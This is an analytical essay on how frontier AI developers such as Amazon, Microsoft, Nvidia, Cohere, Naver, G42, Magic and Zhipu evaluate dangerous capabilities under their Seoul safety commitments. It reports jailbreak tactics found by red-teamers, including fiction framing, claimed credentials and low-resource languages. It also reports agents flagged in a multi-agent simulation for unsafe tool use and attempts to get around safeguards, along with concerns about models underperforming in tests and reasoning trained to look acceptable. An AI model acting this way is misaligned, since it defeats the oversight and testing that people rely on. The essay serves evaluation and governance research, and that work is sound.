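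To test the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, the team gave it forty capture-the-flag challenges. Nova Premier showed more security knowledge than Nova Pro but solved no more of the challenges. Amazon's cybersecurity teams also worked with the model on two harder tasks. They tried to develop malware that no security software would detect, and they tested whether the model could find known flaws in old versions of open-source programs, from before those flaws were fixed. They concluded that refusals and filters stopped the model when requests became advanced.

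That conclusion is about safeguards, and so are some of the capture-the-flag results. In one challenge, Nova Premier planned an attack on a Python program, but a content filter blocked it before it wrote the final code. In others, the team attributed unfinished attacks to the model's safety training rather than a lack of skill. If they were right, the test understated what the model could do for someone who had removed that training. A maximal capability evaluation should distinguish between these explanations, which testing with the filters on can't do.

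The team used RE-Bench to test Nova Premier on automated AI research. One task was to repair a language model whose embeddings, which convert words into numbers, were damaged. Nova Premier worked out the damaged model's dimensions from error messages, correcting its guesses as it went, but the model it submitted didn't run. On another task, it rebuilt a model using only a short list of permitted operations and got it working but didn't improve the result.

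METR reviewed the full transcripts of six tasks, rescored the submissions, and found that every solution either failed to work or performed materially worse than the reference solution. It saw no sign that refusals had made Nova Premier seem less capable than it was, and judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. However, filters had been active in another part of the testing, so METR recommended repeating some of that work without safeguards in case the model had performed below its ability.

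That part was a simulation in which copies of the model worked together or competed on research projects while other AI models judged their conduct. In 100 rounds, the judges flagged 32.2% of Nova Premier's agents for review, compared with 17.4% of Nova Pro's. Their rubric covered unsafe use of tools and attempts to get around safeguards. The team attributed the increase to the model's ability to handle more complex interactions and wrote that none of the behaviour crossed a critical threshold. This offers little reassurance, because Amazon's threshold concerns a model's ability to automate research, and a model could misuse its tools in every round without coming any closer to it.

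### What changed for Nova 2.0 Lite

Amazon repeated the evaluation with a next-generation model, Nova 2.0 Lite. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, found this model safe to release as well. Amazon chose it because it was the generally available model in the series, and promised reports on other Nova models as they became generally available.

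| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, hazardous biology | 82% | 84% | 82% | Not given |
| WMDP-Chem, hazardous chemistry | 63% | 66% | 71% | Not given |
| ProtocolQA, repairing laboratory protocols | 34% | 48% | 49% | 79% |
| BioLP-bench, finding mistakes in protocols | 11% | 23% | 24% | 38.4% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 30% | 29% | 22.1% |

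These scores put Amazon well behind the leaders in biology. Grok 4 had scored 60% on the virology test five months earlier. Amazon therefore has a reasonable case for lighter testing than a company at the frontier. However, it described Nova 2.0 Lite as "frontier-scale", and the model beat the average expert virologist on that test.

The biggest improvement was in the human testing for CBRN weapons. Nemesys ran a study of all four weapon types with nearly 800 participants. The company concluded that the model was below the overall threshold but gave meaningful help with radiological weapons by improving the scientific and technical parts of attack plans. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring for relevant topics.

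Amazon acted on the finding even though the framework didn't require new safeguards for a model below the threshold. This is good evidence that Amazon can commission a difficult test, understand the result and change a product because of it. The finding also weakens xAI's case for skipping radiological tests of Grok 4. That case rested partly on the information being secret, but Nemesys found that a much weaker model could still improve the planning.

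Amazon published hardly any details of the study. It did not report, for example, how many participants worked without the model or how large the radiological effect was. The study may also have had too few participants to support its reassuring results. If Nemesys split 800 people evenly among four weapon types, and then between those with and without the model, each group had 100. Comparing groups of that size would usually detect a difference of 20 percentage points in success rates but miss one of 10.

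The cyber testing was also more realistic. Amazon's testers used Hack The Box, a commercial training service with simulated company networks. They first let the model attack by itself, then gave it extra context where it had failed, and finally had a person work alongside it. They reported a marginal benefit in attacks on cloud systems, but no benefit large enough to cross the threshold. On Cybench, Nova 2.0 Lite improved on Nova Pro by 7.5%, mostly on the easiest challenges.

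The team still tended to present failures as good behaviour. In one Cybench challenge, the model had to work out how many bytes a program used to store a list and answered four instead of eight. Amazon wrote that this "avoided completing the final flag extraction step", which makes the mistake sound like a precaution. Elsewhere it wrote that the model's abilities "naturally align with legitimate security education". A model may fail at advanced attacks because it can't carry them out, and a better scaffold or further training might change that.

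METR again reviewed the RE-Bench transcripts and found that the model was below the threshold for automated AI research. This time Amazon printed METR's statement instead of paraphrasing it. METR said it had relied mainly on Amazon's results, and on information that helped it rule out severe under-elicitation. This partly answers the concern METR had raised about Nova Premier. However, neither report describes a helpful-only version of the model. The second report lists multi-agent tests among its methods but gives no results, so readers can't tell whether the increase in flagged behaviour continued.

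### Microsoft's two-stage test

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) also came out in February and traces its origin to the Seoul commitments. Microsoft set up a screening stage so that it would need to run demanding evaluations only on its most capable models.

In the screening stage, which it calls a leading indicator assessment, Microsoft uses benchmarks for six general abilities, including scientific reasoning, software engineering and tool use, and doesn't test for dangerous ones. The benchmarks must be hard enough that the best models typically score below 70%. Microsoft reasons that a model is unlikely to be dangerous in a specialist area unless it is also very capable in general.

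A model that shows "frontier capabilities" in the screening goes on to a deeper assessment, where evaluators test directly for each danger. They fine-tune the model for the task or give it better tools, matching their effort to the resources of a likely attacker. They then rate the model low, medium, high or critical for each danger. Microsoft must bring a high or critical risk down to medium before release. If it can't, it must pause development and deployment.

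On paper, Microsoft's approach is better than Amazon's in some respects. Microsoft's latest text describes elicitation more fully, and its "high" risk level begins well before a model can do everything an attacker needs.

| Danger | Amazon's threshold | Microsoft's high level |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | A non-expert could reliably produce and deploy a weapon | Meaningful help for someone with a science education to develop and deliver a known weapon, or for a PhD-level expert to develop and deliver a new one |
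| Cyberattacks | A moderately skilled attacker could find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Meaningful help for a low-to-medium-skilled attacker in highly disruptive attacks |
| Autonomy and AI research | The model replaces human researchers and fully automates the work | The model does several days' worth of general work, or the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level |

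The weakness is in how Microsoft selects models for the deeper assessment. In the 2025 version of its framework, Microsoft defined frontier capabilities as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one general ability, or performance beyond it in most of them. Suppose the best models on the market could already help a science graduate make a known pathogen, and Microsoft built one just as good. Microsoft's model would meet the company's definition of high risk, but the framework wouldn't require the deeper assessment because the model hadn't gone beyond the frontier.

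The screening could also miss a narrowly specialised model, since Microsoft had no exception like METR's for models specially trained on chemical or biological data. Microsoft acknowledged that general benchmarks were a stopgap and planned to test more directly for dangerous abilities as evaluations improved.

### The 2026 revision

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2026, repeats that plan almost word for word. Microsoft still screens AI models with general benchmarks, but it now also models each risk to identify the technical obstacles an attacker faces, which can rule out some scenarios early.

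The more important change is in which models Microsoft screens. The first version covered any model that Microsoft's teams were optimising for frontier capabilities or that Microsoft expected to have them, plus any model that used more than 10^26 computing operations in pre-training. Microsoft now screens models that fall under the frontier rules of laws such as the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, as well as models that it has substantially fine-tuned. "Frontier capabilities" still trigger a deeper assessment, but Microsoft dropped the definition of the term, so outsiders can't tell what result would trigger one.

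Microsoft also dropped its promise to repeat deeper assessments at least every six months, and now repeats them only when something material changes. But it added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list of dangers, and now has experts independent of the development team decide whether to involve outsiders. It hasn't set thresholds for either new danger and writes that it is still researching how to evaluate them.

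Microsoft tied its framework to the law, which made the framework's scope easier to check, but the Seoul pledge now adds little where the law requires nothing. Because a company can do more than its framework requires, the best evidence is what Microsoft did with its own models.

### The tests of MAI-Thinking-1

In June 2026, Microsoft's AI division, Microsoft AI, launched seven models covering reasoning, coding, images and speech. It trained the reasoning model from scratch on 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips and published a long technical report on it, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). Microsoft AI called the model competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on many benchmarks. In side-by-side comparisons on everyday tasks, human raters preferred the Microsoft model in 49% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 45%.

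Safety researchers and recruited annotators ran more than 2,170 test scenarios on successive versions, each lasting five to ten turns of conversation. The scenarios covered 25 kinds of policy violation. A few tactics caused most failures, such as presenting a harmful request as fiction or claiming a professional credential. Training on these findings reduced the overall success of attacks in the main problem areas by about 22%.

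Microsoft AI also built a set of about 9,500 jailbreak prompts. The most sophisticated ones, which adapt to the model's replies, worked 26.8% of the time against MAI-Thinking-1, compared with 25.1% to 32.3% against three rival models.

Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group outside the division, tested the model separately, as did paid contractors. They focused on automated attacks, misuse of code, harm to people's mental health, and languages other than English. They found that in Yoruba, Burmese and several other languages, the model provided content it reliably refused to provide in English. Microsoft AI added training data in those languages, which closed much of the gap.

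This shows that Microsoft has skilled testers whose findings change its products, but their work here is product red-teaming. In the same part of the report, Microsoft AI states that dangerous capability and uplift evaluations "are out of scope for this release". It did include chemical and biological weapons in its safety benchmark, and reported some of its largest gains over Sonnet 4.6 in that area. The benchmark measures whether a model handles such requests safely without refusing harmless ones, not how much the model would help someone who got past the refusals.

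CyberSecEval 4, part of the public series that Meta started, was the closest thing to a cyber capability test. Microsoft AI also left tool use out of its internal red-teaming, although it was selling the model partly as a coding agent that uses tools.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* refers readers to the technical report for safety information and doesn't mention the Frontier Governance Framework or give the model a risk rating. Its "Acceptable use policy" entry reads "The provider has not supplied this information", although Microsoft is the provider.

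### Why Microsoft may have left them out

The model's size may explain this. A standard estimate of the computing used in training is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens, the small pieces of text a model learns from. MAI-Thinking-1 has about 34.7 billion active parameters and learned from 33.55 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning, which comes to about 7 × 10^24 operations. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and California's rules for frontier models start at 10^26. Unless reinforcement learning added another 3 × 10^24, the model was probably below both thresholds and therefore outside the scope of Microsoft's revised framework.

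In that case Microsoft AI kept to the framework, but the omission is harder to defend as proportionate. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 87.7% on LiveCodeBench, while METR's template for weaker developers gives a reference score of 48.8%, though probably on a different edition of the test. The template would have required a developer to test a model this strong much more thoroughly for dangerous abilities, regardless of its training cost.

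Microsoft AI could also have done a relative capability assessment based on public biology and hacking benchmarks, which would have taken less work. The model's coding results already provide some evidence on autonomy. It solves 52.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a test of practical software engineering, so it probably can't do "the vast majority" of coding tasks at expert level, but Microsoft AI didn't make this argument.

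Fine-tuning makes the omission more serious because further training can weaken a model's refusals or strengthen its skills in a dangerous field. *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Microsoft AI's launch post, announced that developers would be able to tune the weights themselves for the first time. The 2026 framework gives the ability to fine-tune a model as an example of a change that calls for a new deeper assessment, but that rule applies only to a model that has already had one.

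### Models from other developers

Amazon's framework covers only frontier models "developed by Amazon". Read literally, Microsoft's legal criterion could include OpenAI's most capable models, but elsewhere Microsoft describes its framework as governing "first party" development. The most capable model in either company's catalogue may therefore come from another developer and fall outside its framework.

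Microsoft screens a third party's model only if it fine-tunes the model with more than a third of the compute used to create it. If Microsoft doesn't know the original compute, it assumes 10^25 operations, which puts the limit at about 3.3 × 10^24. In that case, Microsoft could fine-tune someone else's model with nearly half as much compute as the estimate for MAI-Thinking-1's pre-training without triggering the screening.

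For an unmodified OpenAI model, this in effect leaves dangerous capability evaluations to OpenAI. That is sensible up to a point, because OpenAI can test a version without refusals, knows how it trained the model, and employs far more specialists in these evaluations than a reseller would. Microsoft's wider AI governance programme also covers everything it deploys and may add its own tests. But selling a thoroughly tested model doesn't give Microsoft the ability to test MAI-Thinking-1, and Microsoft's framework wouldn't require it to look for anything OpenAI missed.

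### How many people do this work

Neither company has published the size of its evaluation team. Amazon's two reports list ten authors in total, five of whom signed both, which suggests a stable group. But author lists are poor evidence of staffing, because some authors may be managers or may spend most of their time on bias and content safety, which are also part of responsible AI. The Nova Premier report credits the malware tests to Amazon's internal cybersecurity teams without naming their members, and Nemesys ran the human studies of CBRN risks. Amazon also writes that it works with specialised firms and academics to red-team its models for CBRN risks. It probably has a small in-house evaluation team that can call on its security staff and pay for outside expertise in weapons.

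Microsoft's report on MAI-Thinking-1 is signed collectively and doesn't identify anyone whose main job is dangerous capability evaluation. The amount of red-teaming suggests that Microsoft didn't lack the staff for such evaluation. If each of the 2,170 red-teaming scenarios took half an hour to run and record, the total was about 1,085 hours, or 27 weeks of full-time work for one person. Spending a few of those weeks on biology and hacking benchmarks would have given Microsoft at least the weakest kind of capability evidence.

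Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* describes research on evaluation methods with government institutes in the United States, Britain, Australia and Singapore, and a red-teaming alliance with 18 universities. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* claims that the company expanded the range of risks its internal evaluations cover. These statements make it likely that some employees understand severe risks well, but they don't show that anyone has tested a Microsoft model for those risks. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade Microsoft or Amazon.

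Amazon fits the Frontier Model Forum's account of the pledge fairly well. It published thresholds and then tested two models against them, the second more thoroughly than the first. Its weak points are elicitation and a tendency to interpret a model's failure at a task as restraint, and its own staff could correct both. Microsoft wrote the more careful framework and had at least as many resources, but it tested its new reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, mainly for problems its red teams already knew how to find. Its framework gives the final decision on a release to the executives responsible for AI governance, who are further from the product team than Amazon's senior vice president. The published report on MAI-Thinking-1 contains no dangerous capability evaluation on which they could base that decision.

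## The other signatories, from Nvidia and Cohere to Mistral and Zhipu

Microsoft's best defence for skipping dangerous capability tests was that MAI-Thinking-1 probably fell below the level at which the company's framework applied. Several of the thirteen remaining signatories rely on a similar defence, and some wrote it into their frameworks. Nvidia, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic each published a framework. IBM and Samsung published other kinds of documents, and METR's December 2025 list included no framework from the other six.

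### What sets off a test

According to METR, only Magic and G42 of the five have capability thresholds, and only G42 commits to full elicitation. The five also differ in what triggers thorough testing of a model.

| Company | What leads to fuller testing | Who tests | Who oversees or decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | A high score in a preliminary risk assessment | Engineering teams and red-teamers | For the top score, an independent committee |
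| Cohere | An approaching launch | Modelling staff, with outside penetration testers | The Chief Scientist |
| G42 | Cheap tests that can't rule out a dangerous ability | G42, with advice from outside experts | A four-person governance board |
| Naver, 2024 | Three months passing, or a sixfold rise in performance | Teams from across the company | The board of directors |
| Naver, 2026 | The likely impact of a service | Service teams, guided by an AI Safety Center | The board of directors |
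| Magic | A score above 50% on a coding benchmark | Engineers, perhaps with outside advisers | The leadership and the board of directors |

Nvidia gave itself the broadest exemption. In *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) define a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced existing models, and state that Nvidia has none in development. The Seoul commitments also cover models that match the most advanced ones, which Nvidia's definition excludes however dangerous they are.

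Nvidia does assess its lesser models. It scores each from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and uses the highest of the three scores. Text generation scores a 2 and a "wide variety of undefined capabilities" scores a 5, so a general-purpose language model could plausibly get either. At 5, a committee has to approve a detailed assessment, while at 2 the engineers only document their results. A team can also lower a 5 to a 4 by technically restricting the model to conditions the team has tested. But Nvidia releases open models, and such restrictions are hard to enforce once other people have the weights.

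For each hazard, Nvidia then calculates a score with a maximum of 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4 and each of the other terms from 0.5 to 2. The formula leaves out the number of victims. A hazard with a "very low" probability can therefore score at most 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, even if it is a pandemic, while Nvidia's own example of disinformation scores 49. Simkin and colleagues add that frontier models need stress tests against extreme but plausible scenarios, which would help find such hazards. But they also write that the numbers are mainly useful for comparing one risk with another, which the formula does badly.

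Before a release, Nvidia gives the highest priority to Garak, a free tool that tries known attacks on a model. Its role is roughly that of Microsoft's red teams, measuring how easily someone can make a model misbehave. For hazardous knowledge, Simkin and colleagues name the WMDP benchmark and suggest that engineers could repurpose others, such as a chemistry dataset that might show whether a model can generate toxic compounds. Their text, which applies from August 2025, contains no results for any Nvidia model. That same month, xAI published Grok 4's scores on purpose-built tests of virology and hacking.

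Cohere rejects the whole approach. Cohere (2025) argues that research on catastrophic risks often lacks clear threat models, and that studies of biological weapons cover access to information but ignore the later steps in making a weapon and do not systematically compare language models with the internet. The company prefers to focus on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". These criticisms were reasonable for much of the early research. They are weaker after Nemesys's radiological findings for Amazon, though Amazon published too little about that study to satisfy a sceptic.

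Cohere considers a model ready to launch if tests show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions. This rule can catch a model that has become more biased or easier to hack, and Cohere tests for both. It publishes results on BOLD, a benchmark for bias, and pays outsiders to attack the software packages in which customers run its models. But the rule can't catch growth in dangerous abilities, which is what the Seoul thresholds are for. A model that has learned a lot of virology since the last version would pass, because it hasn't become worse at anything.

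Cohere also argues that risk depends on context. It rates malware as an unlikely harm because its customers are businesses that control what their staff do with a model, and concedes that the same model in a consumer chatbot would have "a different risk profile". By June 2026, Cohere was advertising Command A+, its most powerful language model yet, as "available open-source". People can download it without working for a business that controls how they use it, so by Cohere's own reasoning, the open release called for a new assessment of misuse.

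### Naver's change of direction

Naver released a safety framework soon after the summit. *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework*, a report in The Asia Business Daily, described it as the first attempt of its kind in South Korea. Naver aimed to check "frontier AI" for signs of loss of control every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold (NAVER, 2024). None of the other four companies scheduled its tests at fixed intervals. But Naver set no evaluation cycle for a lower class, "hyper-scale AI", and didn't specify which class its HyperCLOVA X models belonged to. It listed biochemical weapons as an example of misuse but didn't describe a test for them.

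On 7 July 2026 NAVER replaced this framework with its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), under which staff assess services, such as a shopping assistant, instead of models. The new version drops the quarterly tests, the loss-of-control category and any mention of weapons. Teams now consider threats to life and physical safety, economic harm and unjust discrimination. If a service falls in a high-risk area under South Korea's new AI law and could have a large impact, they assess it before launch.

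Naver explains that its services now combine its own models with other companies', and that the same model can need different precautions in different services. This makes sense for a company that mostly assembles products from existing models. Fraud, for example, is a bigger concern for a shopping assistant than pathogens are. But Naver still develops models, and whether a model contains the information needed to make a weapon doesn't depend on the service that uses it.

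Naver had set up an AI Safety Center in March 2026 under its chief corporate responsibility officer, with dedicated staff and some independence from the service teams. Within four months, Naver had therefore created the kind of team that could have carried out its first framework and dropped the tests that team might have run. The center may still examine models for severe dangers, since Naver gives it responsibility for safety "from the model to the service". But the results Naver has described are of a different kind, such as those from a public red-teaming challenge in April 2024, where participants tried to make language models produce harmful answers in seven areas, including discrimination and cyberattacks.

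### G42's borrowed yardstick

G42 has the most developed plan of the five. METR and SaferAI, another non-profit that studies AI risk, helped write it. G42's evaluators start with public and in-house benchmarks related to biological weapons and cyberattacks. G42 presumes its model is below the danger threshold if it scores lower than another company's model known to be "definitively below" it. If these tests leave any doubt, G42 promises an in-depth evaluation with fine-tuning and tools to overcome refusals. It may also test models built for Arabic or Hindi in those languages, a sensible precaution given what Microsoft's testers found in Yoruba and Burmese.

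This is the Frontier Model Forum's relative capability assessment, which works only if someone else has tested a suitable reference model well. Leading developers can no longer rule out danger for their best models, so the reference has to be an older or weaker one. Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite might be a suitable reference for biology, but Amazon's threshold is higher than G42's in some respects, so a model that falls below Amazon's threshold could still exceed G42's.

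According to The National's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025), G42 does its own risk analysis with input from outside safety experts. Its chief responsible AI officer, Andrew Jackson, leads the governance board. The other three members are the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel, so the board is further from the people building models than Amazon's senior vice president is. In a release distributed by PR Newswire, G42 also announced an "X-Risks Leaderboard" that covers cyber, chemical and biological risks and is built on an in-house evaluation suite. If G42's own staff designed that suite, it is the best sign of evaluation capacity among these five companies.

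A leaderboard doesn't show that anyone used the tests to decide on a release. The annual transparency reports G42 promised would be the place to show that, and the first would have been due in early 2026.

### Magic and the 50% line

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, made the clearest promise to increase its efforts as its models improve. If a model scores above 50% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full set of dangerous capability evaluations and planned safeguards to its policy before it develops the model much further or releases it. If suitable evaluations aren't ready by then, Magic halts development until they are.

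The evaluations would cover cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy themselves and survive without human help, and potentially biological weapons. Magic's engineers run the coding benchmarks and must tell the leadership and the board immediately if a model exceeds the threshold. An appointed employee also reports the current scores to the board every quarter.

50% is low by 2026 standards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to it in 2024, and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 has since far exceeded it. A coding company whose models still couldn't reach 50% would probably struggle to find customers.

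It is harder to establish whether a Magic model has crossed the 50% line, which would oblige the company to revise its policy. METR's December 2025 list marks the frameworks that had changed since publication, and Magic's isn't marked. Most likely, either no model had passed 50%, one had and Magic was holding it back while it prepared the evaluations, or Magic had broken its promise. METR could also have missed a revision. The quarterly scores would settle the question, but under Magic's policy, they go to the board.

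Even a company that follows this policy faithfully leaves the hardest work until last. If four engineers needed three months to build tests for all four dangers, Magic would have to stop developing its main product for that time, just as it became good enough to sell. Magic would therefore have a strong incentive to decide that a less thorough set of tests is adequate, and Magic itself makes that decision. It could avoid this by building the tests while its models are still weak, but then it would be paying for evaluators before its policy required any.

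### The eight without a framework

IBM and Samsung at least responded to Seoul, and METR mentioned their documents in a March 2025 footnote on similar ones. Samsung's document covers on-device AI. Models small enough to run on a phone are good candidates for light testing, so Samsung has a decent case for it as long as it builds nothing else. IBM's document contains no such argument, because it summarizes the company's existing governance without addressing severe risks separately.

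The other six are 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. When METR drew up its December list, 01.AI and MiniMax had had about ten months to publish something, and the other four, which were original signatories, had had 19 months.

A company missing from the list may still have written something. Under the European Union's code of practice, companies that sign it must assess a model with systemic risk before putting it on the European market. They send their reports on such models to the EU's AI Office, with updates at least every six months for their most capable ones. A company could therefore have a serious testing process that it describes only to regulators. Mistral, as a European developer, is the most likely of the six to be in that position. Private reports wouldn't fulfill its Seoul promise to publish a framework, but it might have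 more evaluation capacity than its public record suggests.

### How far behind Zhipu is

The evidence on Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is much better. In June 2026, it released the weights of its model GLM-5.2. According to the Future of Life Institute, it had still not published a framework by then. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers.

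CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cyber skills it was similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Both gaps fit the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which cites data putting the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the test.

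| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| OTIS AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| PortBench, rewriting software in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| CTF-Archive, hacking challenges | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| ExploitBench, building working exploits | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |

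All three models score close to the maximum on the first two tests, so their results barely differ. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private so that nobody can train on it, GLM-5.2 scores little more than half as much as GPT-5.5. A company that picks its own benchmarks can easily misjudge how its models compare with others, even if it is being honest.

Zhipu seems to have overestimated GLM-5.2's coding ability. The company placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 when it ran its own software engineering test. One would expect an overestimate in a product announcement, whereas a company trying to justify light testing would have an incentive to understate its model's ability.

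CAISI also noted that Zhipu had reported no results of its own on cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, but it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how fully, but didn't check whether the answers were correct. The result therefore shows that the model's biology safeguards are weak, but not how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

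Zhipu could afford an in-house evaluation team. It had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and investors valued it at about $65 billion in July 2026. Ten evaluators at an assumed $200,000 each would cost $2 million a year, or about 2% of its 2025 revenue.

### How much the distance excuses

Scaling evaluation effort to capability is a good principle for developers that are far enough behind. Claude Opus 4, one of the models for which developers couldn't rule out danger, came out in May 2025. A developer that always trailed by two years would reach the same level around May 2027 and could reasonably rely on a few simple benchmarks until then. Zhipu, which trails by four to eight months, would have reached that level between September 2025 and January 2026, so the same principle now requires more of it than a few simple benchmarks.

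CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. If that is right, no signatory that publishes the weights of its best model, including Cohere with Command A+, was closer to the leaders than Zhipu at that point. It would take a similar test to find out how far Cohere was behind Zhipu. Nvidia said in 2025 that it was developing nothing at the frontier, and Naver now builds its services partly on outside models. The case for lighter testing is stronger for these companies than for Zhipu.

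Much then depends on what a company compares its models with. Nvidia's definition uses the best existing model, so a developer that stayed six months behind would never meet it, even if its models became far more dangerous than today's leaders. Magic's fixed score avoids this flaw. So does G42's comparison with a model known to be safe, because a company whose models keep improving will eventually overtake that model. Cohere compares each model with its predecessor, which doesn't measure how close the model is to being dangerous.

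A company whose models trail the frontier can reasonably skip an uplift study with hundreds of volunteers, but it has little excuse for leaving out inexpensive public benchmarks such as WMDP or Cybench. Without these scores, it is only guessing that its models are too weak to pose a serious risk.

A wrong guess is more serious when a model is released openly, as Meta's Llama models were. If someone invents a better scaffold, other people can apply it to the old model, and the developer can't stop them. Tests before an open release should therefore allow for future improvements. They should also assume that users will remove the model's refusals, which CAISI points out is possible for any open-weight model. G42's summary of its framework is consistent with this approach, since it mentions open-source release only at the lowest of four security levels.

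Open weights make testing easier because outsiders don't need the developer's permission. CAISI could examine GLM-5.2 without any help from Zhipu. But CAISI's report is dated 8 July 2026, 22 days after the release, when nobody could have recalled the model.

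## Whether outside evaluators can take the place of an in-house team

A late adopter could reasonably ask why it should pay its own evaluators if a government institute can test a model for free, and as well as CAISI tested GLM-5.2. Whether it needs them depends on the terms outside evaluators work on and how much of an evaluation happens where they have no access.

### Institutes, non-profits and contractors

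| | Government institute | Non-profit reviewer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | CAISI, UK AI Security Institute | METR | Nemesys Insights, Irregular |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Usually donors, sometimes the developer | The developer |
| Access to the model | Whatever the developer grants, or everything if the weights are public | Varies, and may be only the developer's results and transcripts | Whatever the contract provides, often before release |
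| Length of tests | At most 22 days for GLM-5.2 | Seldom public | Seldom public |
| Who may publish | The institute if the weights are public, otherwise by agreement | Depends on the agreement | Usually the developer |
| Who can act on the result | The developer | The developer | The developer |

A government institute doesn't depend on developers' fees, but it usually needs their permission to test a model. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a scheme for the US government to examine frontier models before release. The scheme is voluntary, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. A company can therefore decline, or agree only on terms that suit it, and those terms may cover publication of the findings. The UK institute's findings on Grok 4 appeared in xAI's model card, and xAI later deleted some of them.

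METR's work on Amazon's Nova models was mostly a review of tests that Amazon had run. A reviewer in that position needs to know a great deal about how the developer treated the model. In its template for a safety framework, METR lists what a developer should tell its evaluators, including:

- whether anyone spent at least a full working week getting the model to do its best on complex tasks;
- whether the reasoning the evaluators can read is a summary, or whether training rewarded the model for making it look acceptable;
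- whether the model has unusual abilities that appear only with tools or settings the evaluators don't have.

Only employees can answer these questions, and they have to know the model well to answer them correctly.

Developers usually have the most control over an outside evaluation when they hire a contractor. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits which found that many "external" assessments were hybrids in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, defined its scope, and could sometimes veto the publication of bad results. They also cite a concern that such arrangements favour quick, quantitative tests over slower studies of how people use a system.

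The length of outside tests is the hardest of these terms to find out. METR's template sets no minimum. A test that takes little calendar time can still require many hours of work. Nearly 800 people took part in Nemesys's weapons study for Amazon. If each spent four hours on it, they spent nearly 3,200 hours, or about 80 working weeks, before anyone scored the results.

### Which stages an outsider can reach

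Outside evaluators can test a finished model on their own if they have access to it, as CAISI did. But much of an evaluation takes place before or after the testing.

METR's template calls for light tests each time a model's effective computing power doubles, after each phase of later training, and before the developer gives new teams access. A model with 16 times its predecessor's effective computing power would pass through four doublings and so need at least four rounds of tests before the final one. CAISI got GLM-5.2 on the same day as everyone else and could test only the finished version. Developers can bring contractors in earlier, but an employee still has to choose which unfinished version to test, connect it to the contractor's systems and decide whether training should continue.

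Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can train it further to elicit its capabilities. If the developer keeps the weights private, an outsider needs access to its training systems or is limited to the fine-tuning the developer sells to customers. An outsider can also check the developer's elicitation, as METR did for Nova 2.0 Lite, but someone at the company has to do the elicitation first.

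**Tests of internal use.** Developers often use a model internally before they sell it. Under METR's template, they would first test whether an AI agent could get around its restrictions there, for example to sabotage important work. These tests depend on the company's own code, permissions and logs. An evaluator who could only send prompts to Grok 4.6 couldn't have judged what damage it might do while speeding up xAI's chat service. An auditor with enough access could, but employees would have to provide that access and explain the system.

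Outside specialists are often better than in-house staff at interpreting results in their field. A software engineer, for example, might have missed the radiological risk that Nemesys found in Nova 2.0 Lite. But Amazon still had to compare that finding with its own threshold and judge what its filters would catch. Interpretation is therefore best shared, although an outsider could make those judgments too if the company fully disclosed its thresholds and safeguards.

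**Fixing safeguards.** Nemesys found the radiological problem and could have tested the repair, but only Amazon could change its own filters and monitoring.

A company could give an outside evaluator a veto over releases, but none of the late adopters' frameworks described above does so. METR's template requires a third party to approve the safety argument before a developer internally uses a model that can automate a certain amount of AI research. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 came too late to affect that model's release.

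### What outsiders do better, and where they fall short

The best reason to use outside evaluators is that expertise is scarce. Few companies could recruit hundreds of volunteers for a weapons study and experts to score the volunteers' work. Specialists can also serve several clients, as SecureBio did with xAI and Meta. But Ziosi and colleagues note that only a handful of well-resourced organisations can run rigorous outside evaluations. If every late adopter relied on them, some would have to wait, and a developer in a hurry might choose whichever evaluator was free.

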